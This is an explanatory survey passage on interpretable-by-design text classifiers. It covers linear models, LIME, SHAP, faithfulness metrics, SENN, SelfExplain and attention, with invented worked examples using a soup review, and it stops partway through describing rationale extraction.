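# Text classifiers built to be interpretable: self-explaining models, concept bottlenecks and sparse features

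## What it means for a text classifier to explain itself

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, a positive or negative review, or the department that should answer a complaint. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers and don't show how they reached it. A second method, applied to the finished network, can estimate which words mattered. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build the classifier so that its explanation consists of the same quantities it uses to compute the label. Such a model is interpretable by design, or "self-explaining". *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the neural versions into five families by the form of the explanation: scores on parts of the input, transparent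 functions, named concepts, comparison with representative cases, and logical rules.

### A model that is its own explanation

Take a classifier that estimates whether a restaurant review is positive, and give it the sentence "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind". The classifier is a bag-of-words logistic regression. It reduces the text to a count of each word, multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. Let the weights (invented for this example) be −1.2 for "cold", +0.9 for "kind" and zero for every other word, with a bias of +0.1. Then

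$$\text{score} = 0.1 - 1.2 + 0.9 = -0.2, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.2}} \approx 0.45$$

and the label is "negative", narrowly. The amount that a word adds to the score is its contribution. The two contributions and the bias are the whole computation, and anyone with a calculator can redo it. They also settle what would have happened otherwise: without "cold" the score is 1.0 and the probability 0.73. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put it, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

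The model is too simple to account for context. "Cold" lowers a review's score by 1.2 points whether it describes the soup or the beer. The model also mishandles negation. If "not" has a weight of −0.5, then "The soup was not cold and the waiter was kind" scores −0.7, which is lower than the original complaint. *Evaluating Modeling Approaches for Experience-Level Classification in Job Description* shows the same weakness on real data. The 2026 paper uses a logistic regression to sort job advertisements by seniority from TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words common to many documents. The classifier reaches 73.5% accuracy, 23 points above a baseline of hand-written text patterns, but it cannot distinguish "you will lead the team" from "the team will lead you". It also gives "lead" the same weight in "lead generation", a phrase from entry-level marketing jobs. Developers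 can partly fix this by adding two-word phrases such as "not cold" as features, but each phrase needs its own weight and enough training examples to learn it, and the list of weights grows quickly.

Neural encoders replaced bag-of-words models because they lift the restriction. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) describes how these models take the words in order and compute a contextualised representation of each one, a list of numbers that depends on the neighbouring words. BERT, the best-known encoder, first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. Developers then fine-tune it by adding an output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. The output layer is often linear, so the last step of a BERT classifier can be the same weighted sum as in the soup example, but over the numbers in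 BERT's representation of the review instead of words such as "cold". A reader can't name what the 412th of those numbers stands for.

### Explaining a finished network

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which explains a prediction by deleting words. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the black-box classifier on each copy and records the probabilities. It then fits a small linear model to those probabilities, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing at most K words to have a non-zero weight. The linear model's weights are the explanation of the prediction.

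SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the words of the text one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. The average output and these contributions add up exactly to the model's output for the text. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs access to the network's internals. It accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each input number, along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, word representations set to zero) to the actual input. These attributions add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

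On the soup model, the last two methods recover what was already visible. Integrated gradients, applied to the score with an empty text as baseline, returns −1.2 and +0.9. For linear models with independent features, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its count and its average count. If "cold" occurs on average once in ten reviews, its SHAP value is −1.08, because SHAP compares the review with an average review instead of an empty one. So a word's attribution depends on the choice of reference even when we know exactly how the model computes its score.

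A deep network has no list of word contributions to read off, so the explanation is an estimate. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, point out that LIME's contributions for a BERT classifier often fail to add up to the classifier's output. SHAP's contributions do add up in theory, but the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, and it is unclear what should replace a removed word. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's sampling and fitting carry uncertainty that users should not overlook.

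These methods can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME's estimate was enough to expose the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. LIME and SHAP are also popular well beyond machine learning research. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, attribute this to software that is easy to apply.

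### Faithful is not the same as plausible

The words "Posting" and "Host" looked like bad reasons for a prediction, and that happened to reveal something about the classifier. An explanation that looks good is weaker evidence of how a model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

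They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers. But the highlights don't show how the system decides, so neither human approval nor improved human performance can establish faithfulness.

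Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking too. Their example is attention weights, which researchers took for built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on them. They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation that approximates a model will differ from it somewhere.

A graded property needs a measure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, use two measures based on deletion. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, the words that the explanation picks out. Then

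$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the rationale removed. Comprehensiveness should be high: taking out the words that mattered should hurt the prediction. The sufficiency score should be low, despite its name, because it is the probability lost when only the rationale remains. If an explanation gives every word a score and selects none, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in that dataset.

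The soup model predicts "negative" with probability 0.55. Two candidate rationales give these results:

| Rationale | P(negative) without it | P(negative) from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| "cold", "kind" | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The rationale "cold" scores far higher on comprehensiveness, and its negative sufficiency means the model is more confident when given that word alone than when given the full sentence. But it omits "kind", which the model also used. The second rationale includes every word that affected the prediction, yet scores only 0.07 on comprehensiveness because the two words' contributions largely cancel. These measures show how much one probability changes when words are deleted, which is useful but not a complete account of the computation.

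With neural networks, a review with its key words deleted may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the probability can drop for that reason alone. The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that raises comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 on one ERASER dataset without changing task performance. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

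### The argument for giving up the black box

One response to the difficulty of measuring faithfulness is to use models that don't require the measurement. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar users should prefer models that are interpretable in the first place. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. Even an explanation whose outputs closely match those of the black box may use different inputs.

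Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model fitted to the scores can depend on race and predict them well even if COMPAS never uses race directly.

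Rudin also calls it a myth, on empirical grounds, that interpretable models must be less accurate. She compares COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors, with a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

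The standard objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, and it is stronger for text than for court records. Rudin makes her claim chiefly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests, and text does not come in that form. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept that transparent models historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, though they think newer designs can stay competitive.

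The performance lost by choosing an interpretable model depends heavily on the task. *Baszta* (2026) compares two safety classifiers for Polish text, a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder and logistic regression on short word and character sequences. The encoder scores 0.911 on the validation data, averaged over categories, and the regression 0.868. On a separate test set from a different source, the scores are 0.496 and 0.462. The gaps are small, though approximate because the two models did not use identical data to set their decision thresholds, and the paper interprets the task as largely a matter of vocabulary. Scherp and colleagues also find that logistic regression beats some elaborate graph-based networks, although fine-tuned transformers (BERT's family of networks) are generally strong. They report that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same dataset differ by as much as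 13 points, so a gap of a few points between papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

A classifier can be readable without relying on word counts. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses a language model to write readable features and an evolutionary search to refine them. It reports the best average accuracy across three benchmarks in a comparison that includes TF-IDF and a language model that classifies without training examples. That language model is a weak baseline on one benchmark, a credit dataset, where it reaches 50.7%, barely above chance.

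### Why short explanations, and how to get them

An exact explanation can still be unreadable. A bag-of-words model with 30,000 non-zero weights is as exact as the soup model, but a long review may activate several hundred of those weights. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any user could understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if the user could inspect every weight. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. This is why researchers are interested in sparsity, which means that only a few words, features or weights are non-zero.

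Designers usually obtain sparsity by adding a penalty to the training objective. An L0 penalty counts the non-zero weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes. Leaving out the bias, the soup model has an L0 value of 2 and an L1 value of 2.1. Readers care about the L0 value because it is the length of the list. Rudin's formulation minimises the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the size of the model. With $\lambda = 0.01$, making the model one term shorter is worth one percentage point of training accuracy. Finding the best short list requires searching through combinations of features, which is computationally hard in general.

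L1 is the practical substitute. It adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a word's weight ends up at exactly zero if moving it away from zero would reduce the training loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights. LIME combines the two ideas. It uses the Lasso, an L1 method, to choose K words and then refits their weights without the penalty.

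A sparsity penalty's effect on faithfulness depends on where the designer applies it. LIME limits its stand-in to K words but doesn't change the network, so the explanation omits any influence from other words. A penalty on the soup model changes the classifier itself, so words with zero weight have no effect on the label and the short list of remaining words is still complete.

### Which step is exact, and which is still a black box?

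Gao and colleagues offer a workable criterion for interpretability by design, which is that the model must use the interpretable parts to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. For example, setting the weight of "cold" to zero raises the probability for the soup review from 0.45 to 0.73. LIME's weights don't meet this criterion, because setting one of them to zero leaves the network's prediction unchanged.

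The criterion is necessary but too easy to satisfy. The 412th number in BERT's representation also lies on the path, though a reader can't interpret it. Training a network with a separate component for "contributions" and printing those doesn't help either. Ji and colleagues warn that, without further constraints, such values can encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among many inputs. A designer can always put a legible sum at the end of a network, so interpretability depends on what goes into the sum.

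For every design, we need to ask which steps are exact and which are still opaque. In the word-count model, every step from the counts to the probability is exact, but the model ignores word order. In BERT with a linear output layer, the final sum is exact and everything before it is opaque. Replacing BERT's unnamed numbers with scores for named concepts, such as "complains about the food", makes the sum readable, but something, usually another neural network, still has to read the review and produce those scores.

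## Predictions built as sums of visible contributions

N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words such as "not cold", give a word-count model some context, but few occur often enough for the model to learn their weights. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word n-grams. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, report that 91% of the three-word n-grams in a financial news dataset appear only once in the training texts. The model learns no weight for an n-gram that is absent from those texts.

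### Weights computed from a language model

Singh and colleagues' model, Aug-GAM (Emb-GAM in an earlier version of the paper), computes an n-gram's weight from its embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents it. GAM stands for generalised additive model, which adds up a separate term for each feature. Aug-GAM feeds each n-gram of a text into BERT on its own, adds up the embeddings and trains one linear classifier on the total. If $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of the i-th n-gram, $w$ the classifier's list of weights and $\beta$ the bias, then

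$$\text{score} = \beta + w \cdot \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

An n-gram therefore contributes $w \cdot \phi(x_i)$, which is the same in every text because BERT processes the n-gram without its surroundings. Training fits only $w$, using the summed embeddings, however many n-grams there are.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, $w = (-1, 1.5)$, and BERT represented "cold soup" as (0.9, −0.2). The contribution of "cold soup" would be −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2. If "lukewarm soup" never occurred in training but had the similar embedding (0.8, −0.1), its contribution would be −0.95. Developers can store all the contributions in a table and then classify texts without BERT, by looking up numbers and adding them.

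Singh and colleagues tested the contributions of unseen phrases on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. They trained a model on one- and two-word n-grams, used it to compute contributions for three-word phrases, and compared these with human sentiment scores. The rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a bag-of-words model trained on three-word phrases.

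Aug-GAM's accuracy on SST-2 is 86.9%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary n-gram counts and 92.4% for a fine-tuned BERT. It trails BERT by four to six points on all four of the paper's classification datasets. Its gain over n-gram counts is less consistent, and is only half a point on a dataset of emotional tweets. When Aug-GAM handles the half of the texts on which it is most confident and BERT handles the rest, average accuracy is about half a point below that of BERT alone. However, BERT then handles the difficult texts, so the predictions for those texts have no exact explanation.

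In Aug-GAM, every step from the text to the label is exact. It remains unclear why BERT's embedding gives "cold soup" a contribution of −1.2 and not −0.3, but a reader can inspect that number and change it. The explanation needs careful reading because n-grams overlap. In a model with one- and two-word n-grams, "not good" affects the score through "not", "good" and "not good", so the reader has to add all three contributions.

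Interactions between distant words are harder to capture. In "The soup they finally brought us was cold", no three- or four-word n-gram contains both "soup" and "cold". Singh and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used the method to predict brain activity from stories. Two small brain regions seemed to respond when "says" occurred together with "me" or "you", which might be several words away. A decision tree, which can test for both words, predicted activity in those regions better than the sum did.

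### A weight that depends on the rest of the text

A more flexible design keeps the sum but computes new weights for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, call it a self-explaining neural network, or SENN. Its prediction has the form

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

The function $h$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ scores, each measuring how strongly one concept is present. The concepts can be as simple as the individual words. A neural network $\theta$ computes a weight for each concept from the whole input. The model multiplies each score by its weight, and the function $g$, usually addition, combines the products. $g$ must keep the terms separate, and its result must never fall when one term rises. There should be few enough concepts for a person to read the list.

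Let the concepts be words, with a score of 1 for each word that is present, and suppose that $\theta$ has learned that coldness is bad in soup and good in beer. The rest of the soup example stays as it was:

| Review | Weight of "cold" | Weight of "kind" | Bias | Score | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold but the waiter was kind | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| The beer was cold and the waiter was kind | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

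A reader can still check that the contributions add up to the score, but the contributions don't show everything the prediction depends on. Replacing "soup" with "beer" raised the score by 2.0, although both words have a contribution of zero. The words affected the score through the network $\theta$, which the explanation doesn't show.

This flexibility could make the explanation worthless. Any black-box classifier $F$ can be written in the form of a SENN by setting $\theta_1(x) = F(x)$ for a concept whose score is always 1 and setting all other weights to zero. The explanation then attributes every prediction to concept 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that a model with unrestricted weights is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

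They therefore want the weights to behave, near each input, like the fixed weights of a linear model. If the concept scores change slightly, the prediction should change by roughly the weights times those changes, which means that $\theta(x)$ should be close to the gradient of $f$ with respect to the concepts. This is hard to enforce directly, so they use the chain rule to express it through the input:

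$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

Here $\nabla_x f$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, and $J_h$ is a table of how fast each concept score changes with each input number. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. When $g$ is plain addition, the product rule reduces the expression inside the norm to $\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla_x \theta_i(x)$. The penalty therefore measures how fast the weights change around the input, giving more emphasis to the weights of concepts that are strongly present.

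In the beer example, the weight on "cold" can change sign between reviews without incurring a penalty. Let an input $d$ measure how drink-like the item in the review is, with 0 for soup and 1 for beer, and ignore all other inputs. If $\theta_{\text{cold}} = -1.2 + 2d$, the weight has a slope of 2 everywhere, so both reviews incur a penalty of 2. Now suppose the weight stays at −1.2 until $d = 0.4$, rises linearly to +0.8 at $d = 0.6$, and stays there. Soup and beer get the same weights as before, but neither review incurs a penalty.

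So the penalty allows weights to depend on context as long as they are steady around the training texts. They can still change sharply in borderline cases. A review of gazpacho, a soup served cold, might have $d = 0.5$, where the weight of "cold" rises at a rate of 10 per unit of $d$. Raising $d$ from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the weight from −0.7 to +0.3. If the training data contains few such reviews, the penalty does little to prevent such sharp changes.

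### How SENN did, and on what data

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable. People can understand explicit explanations immediately, the weights in faithful explanations indicate true importance, and stable explanations are similar for similar inputs.

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one weight at a time to zero, recorded how far the predicted probability dropped, and correlated the drops with the weights. Removing a concept this way avoids the unnatural inputs that word deletion creates. But this kind of model passes the test easily, because in a plain sum, setting $\theta_i$ to zero changes the score by exactly $\theta_i h_i$. A high correlation therefore mostly follows from the model's additive form.

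The more demanding stability test searches near an input for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in the concepts. SENN was considerably more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits, several small tables of measurements from a public repository, the COMPAS court data and a set of small colour photographs, but no text. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention language processing as a next step. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.0%, and a logistic regression 78.5%. Accuracy suffered little, but most neural networks do well at digit recognition. The results are weak evidence about a task like sentiment classification, where word order matters.

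Text would also weaken the stability guarantee, because replacing "soup" with "beer" is not a tiny change in the way that slightly altering the grey in an image of a digit is. For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest a weaker measure that compares an example only with similar examples in the dataset.

For images, SENN also learns its concepts. It trains $h$ to preserve enough information to rebuild the image, encourages it to use few concepts at a time, and illustrates each concept with the training images that activate it most. The stability penalty limits how fast the weights may change relative to the concepts, but not how sharply the concepts may change with the image. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) describes an attack that uses this weakness. A slight alteration to an image of a 9 left the model's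 classification the same and hardly changed the weights, but made the concept scores resemble those of a 2. Across the test set, the altered images were typically closer in concept scores to an image of another digit than an ordinary image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. This attack isn't possible if the concepts are plain words, because a word is either in the text or not.

Ji and colleagues place SENN in a large family of models with input-dependent weights. The family includes B-cos networks, which restrain the weights through their architecture rather than a gradient penalty. Some ordinary networks, such as those built from ReLU units, also have exact local weights. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is a linear function as long as the same units stay switched on. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language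 Processing* (2021) describes a text classifier that extracts these linear weights, assigns them to n-grams and performs comparably to a more complex network. The weights are exact for a given text, but replacing one word can switch units on or off and change the weights.

### Weighting every span of a sentence

Attention also belongs to the family that Ji and colleagues describe. Its weights are never negative and add up to one. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2020) apply such weights to whole phrases in *Self-Explaining Structures Improve NLP Models*. Their extra layer, on top of a transformer, gives a weight to every span, meaning every unbroken stretch of words from a single word to the full sentence. The nine-word soup review has 45 spans.

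The layer builds a vector $h(i,j)$ for the span from word $i$ to word $j$ by combining the transformer's final vectors for those two words. It scores each span vector and converts the scores into weights $\alpha(i,j)$ that add up to one. The classifier predicts the label from the weighted average of all span vectors. Training also rewards a larger sum of squared weights, which is largest when one span has all the weight, so it favours explanations that concentrate on a few spans.

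Sun and colleagues present the weights $\alpha$ as the explanation, but the model contains a more informative one. If $u_y$ is the output layer's weight vector for class $y$, the class score is

$$u_y \cdot \sum_{i,j} \alpha(i,j)\,h(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha(i,j)\,\big(u_y \cdot h(i,j)\big)$$

Each term on the right is the exact contribution of one span vector. Suppose "soup was cold" has weight 0.6 and "waiter was kind" has weight 0.4, and that their vectors give −2.0 and +2.5 for the positive class. The contributions are then −1.2 and +1.0. From the weights alone, a reader could tell that both spans mattered, but not that the first lowered the positive score and the second raised it.

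Even the exact contributions belong to vectors rather than words, because a transformer mixes information from the whole sentence into the vector for each word. The vector for "waiter was kind" may contain information about the soup, so a large weight on that span doesn't prove that the classifier relied on those three words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, classes the layer as an attention-based structure, so the known doubts about attention weights apply here too.

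Adding the layer improved accuracy. The models scored 59.1% on SST-5, a version of the film-review data with five grades of sentiment, and 92.3% on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both scores were records at the time, and both were higher than those of the same networks without the layer. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the layer passing on information about every span. But the classifier therefore still has access to everything the transformer computed, which makes the explanation loose.

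### Phrases from the text and phrases from memory

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two explanation layers to a transformer classifier and uses phrases as its concepts. A parser divides the sentence into grammatical phrases, such as "the good soup", and the model represents each phrase by the average of the transformer's vectors for its words. A separate vector $u_S$ represents the whole sentence, and a standard output layer computes the label from $u_S$.

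The local layer gives each phrase a relevance score. It sets negative numbers in the phrase and sentence vectors to zero, subtracts the sentence vector from the phrase vector, and passes the difference through its own output layer. Rajagopal and colleagues interpret the result as the label probabilities without that phrase. The relevance is the main classifier's probability for the predicted label minus the local layer's. If the main classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 and the local layer gives it 0.35 for the phrase "was cold", the phrase's relevance is 0.55. However, the transformer computes both vectors with the phrase still in the sentence, so both contain information about it. The two probabilities also come from output layers with different weights.

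The global layer stores a vector for every phrase in every training sentence and retrieves the K phrases whose vectors are most similar to $u_S$, where K is 5 or 10. In one example, a reviewer complains about the lack of a comprehensible narrative, and the layer retrieves "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", neither of which occurs in the review.

Each layer also makes its own label prediction during training. The joint loss is

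$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_L$$

where the terms measure the errors of the main classifier, the global layer and the local layer against the correct label. In the reported experiments $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. Rajagopal and colleagues added the layers to two transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, and tested them on film reviews, question types (TREC) and a task of separating subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ). The accuracies, in per cent with K = 5, are:

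| Dataset | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with SelfExplain | XLNet | XLNet with SelfExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 94.6 |
| SST-5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| TREC-6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| TREC-50 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| SUBJ | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

The gains are too small to show that explaining improves a classifier. RoBERTa's 0.3-point improvement on SST-2 amounts to about three sentences in a development set of 872, and Rajagopal and colleagues chose the best of several settings for the loss weights. The table does support the claim that the layers don't reduce accuracy, which is unsurprising because the route from the sentence to the label is the same as in the original classifier.

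### When the explanation beats the full text

Rajagopal and colleagues tested sufficiency with FRESH, which trains a new BERT classifier on the explanations alone. Each explanation contained at most two phrases. On film reviews, the new classifier reached an accuracy of 0.84 with the local layer's phrases and 0.93 with the global layer's retrieved phrases. The best competing method, which chose words by their attention weights, reached 0.81. Accuracy with the complete reviews was 0.90.

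The retrieved phrases can add information about the label because they come from outside the review, whereas an extract from the review probably can't. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help to disambiguate the text. A less flattering explanation is that they may carry the model's own prediction to the new classifier. The model chooses phrases by their similarity to $u_S$, the vector from which it computes the label, and the training loss rewards it for retrieving phrases that predict the label. SelfExplain with XLNet is 94.6% accurate on the SST-2 development set, so its predictions could lift a BERT classifier from 0.90 to 0.93.

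Such a score can't establish faithfulness. In an extreme case, a layer could retrieve "awful" whenever the model predicts "negative" and "great" whenever it predicts "positive". A new classifier that learned this code would be exactly as accurate as the original model, but the explanations would contain no information about how the model processed the review. SelfExplain's phrases are more varied, but "bravo", which it retrieves for one review that it classifies as positive, is close to this extreme. The test is more meaningful for the local layer, whose phrases come from the review, but even there it shows only that the phrases contain evidence for the label, not that the classifier used them.

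The human ratings are open to a similar objection. Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared explanations for 50 film-review sentences. For each, they saw the correct label, the model's prediction and anonymous explanations from SelfExplain and two post-hoc methods: influence functions, which find influential training examples, and saliency, which scores words by their gradients. Rajagopal and colleagues report a 32% gain for SelfExplain in how often the judges thought the explanation adequately justified the prediction, and a 29% improvement in understandability over the best alternative. The judges also gave it higher scores for trust. These ratings measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and a judge who already knows that the prediction is "negative" will probably find "empty theatres" a convincing explanation for it.

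In a smaller experiment, three judges guessed the model's output for 16 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified. Explanations improved their guesses by 22% on average. Guessing the output is a better test of an explanation than asking whether people like it, and including the model's mistakes makes it harder to succeed by guessing the correct label. But a judge who sees "bravo" can guess "positive" without learning what in the sentence led the model to that output.

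### Explanation by architecture and by added loss

Deleting both explanation layers from a trained SelfExplain model changes none of its labels or probabilities, because the main classifier uses only the sentence vector. SelfExplain therefore fails Gao and colleagues' criterion for interpretability by design, which is that changing the interpretable parts must change the output. The other models meet this criterion. Setting the contribution of "cold soup" to zero in Aug-GAM's table raises the score by 1.2, and setting a weight to zero in SENN or in Sun and colleagues' layer removes a term from the calculation.

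Only the training loss ties SelfExplain's explanations to the label. All three predictions depend on the same transformer, so the loss pushes it to produce phrase vectors from which the local layer can predict the label, and sentence vectors that lead the global layer to suitable phrases. With XLNet on SST-2, the resulting agreement with the main classifier's labels, measured by F1 score, is 100% for the global layer and 96.6% for the local layer. However, two good classifiers of film reviews will agree on most labels even if they rely on different words. And when the local layer disagrees with the main classifier, the relevance scores come from a layer that predicts a different label from the one being explained.

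SENN also has an extra loss term, which makes its contributions easier to interpret. With $\lambda = 0$, the contributions may be erratic, but a SENN still adds them to compute its prediction. SelfExplain needs its extra loss terms to relate its explanations to the prediction. With $\alpha = \beta = 0$, nothing trains its local and global output layers, so their explanations have no established connection to the label.

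That relationship needs the same kind of evidence as a post-hoc explanation, and some evidence exists. When Rajagopal and colleagues removed the local layer's top phrase from 50 sentences, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, while the accuracy of people reading the shortened sentences fell by 7%. The local layer evidently finds phrases that matter to the classifier, but it is harder to judge how well it does so without knowing how much removing random phrases of the same length would lower accuracy.

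A developer could use the local layer's output as the predicted label. During training, the layer already combines the phrases' label probabilities in a weighted sum, and the 96.6% agreement suggests that few labels would change. Each term would then be an exact contribution to the prediction, but it would not reflect the phrase alone, because the calculation for every phrase includes the sentence vector. Sun and colleagues' spans have the same weakness. Aug-GAM avoids it by giving BERT one n-gram at a time, but on SST-2 it is 5.5 points less accurate than the BERT classifier given the whole sentence.

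## Selecting words first and classifying only from them

A classifier that reads a whole review can use any word in it, including words its explanation doesn't highlight. Aug-GAM gives BERT one n-gram at a time. A designer can instead select a few words, discard the rest, and have a neural network classify from what remains. The selected words, called the rationale, are the only ones the network can use.

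### Attention leaves every word in play

Researchers often display attention weights as a heat map over the text, but the classifier doesn't use only the highlighted words. The standard formula gives every word a weight above zero, so words that look blank on the heat map still enter the weighted average. Each word's vector also mixes in information from the whole sentence, as in Sun and colleagues' span model. The same is true of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running memory.

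In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in output when the word is left out. They found no consistent correlation, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). They then kept the trained model and replaced its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. Many such alternatives existed, and it is hard to argue that one set of weights explains a prediction when a very different set gives the same one.

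For example, suppose a recurrent network has encoded the complaint about the soup in the vectors for both "soup" and "cold", so that each vector alone would give the positive class a score of −2.0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a combined score of −2.0, as do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as a number that could be set freely, whereas a real model has to compute its weights from the text. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the case against attention remained unproven. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion that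 whether attention counts as explanation depends on the dataset, the model and the definition of explanation.

The reply makes a good case that learned weights contain information about which words matter. But it doesn't show that a word with a small weight had no influence, which is what a reader of a heat map wants to know. The caution still applies to recent language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models told not to say a particular word. In the cases where the pressure to say it was strongest, the word's appearance in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model said the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The paper calls attention weights "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

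### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and chooses words, and the predictor sees only those words and outputs the label. (Lei and colleagues call them the generator and the encoder.) One training step on the soup review goes like this:

1. The selector, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, gives each of the nine words a probability of selection, such as 0.9 for "cold" and 0.1 for "but".
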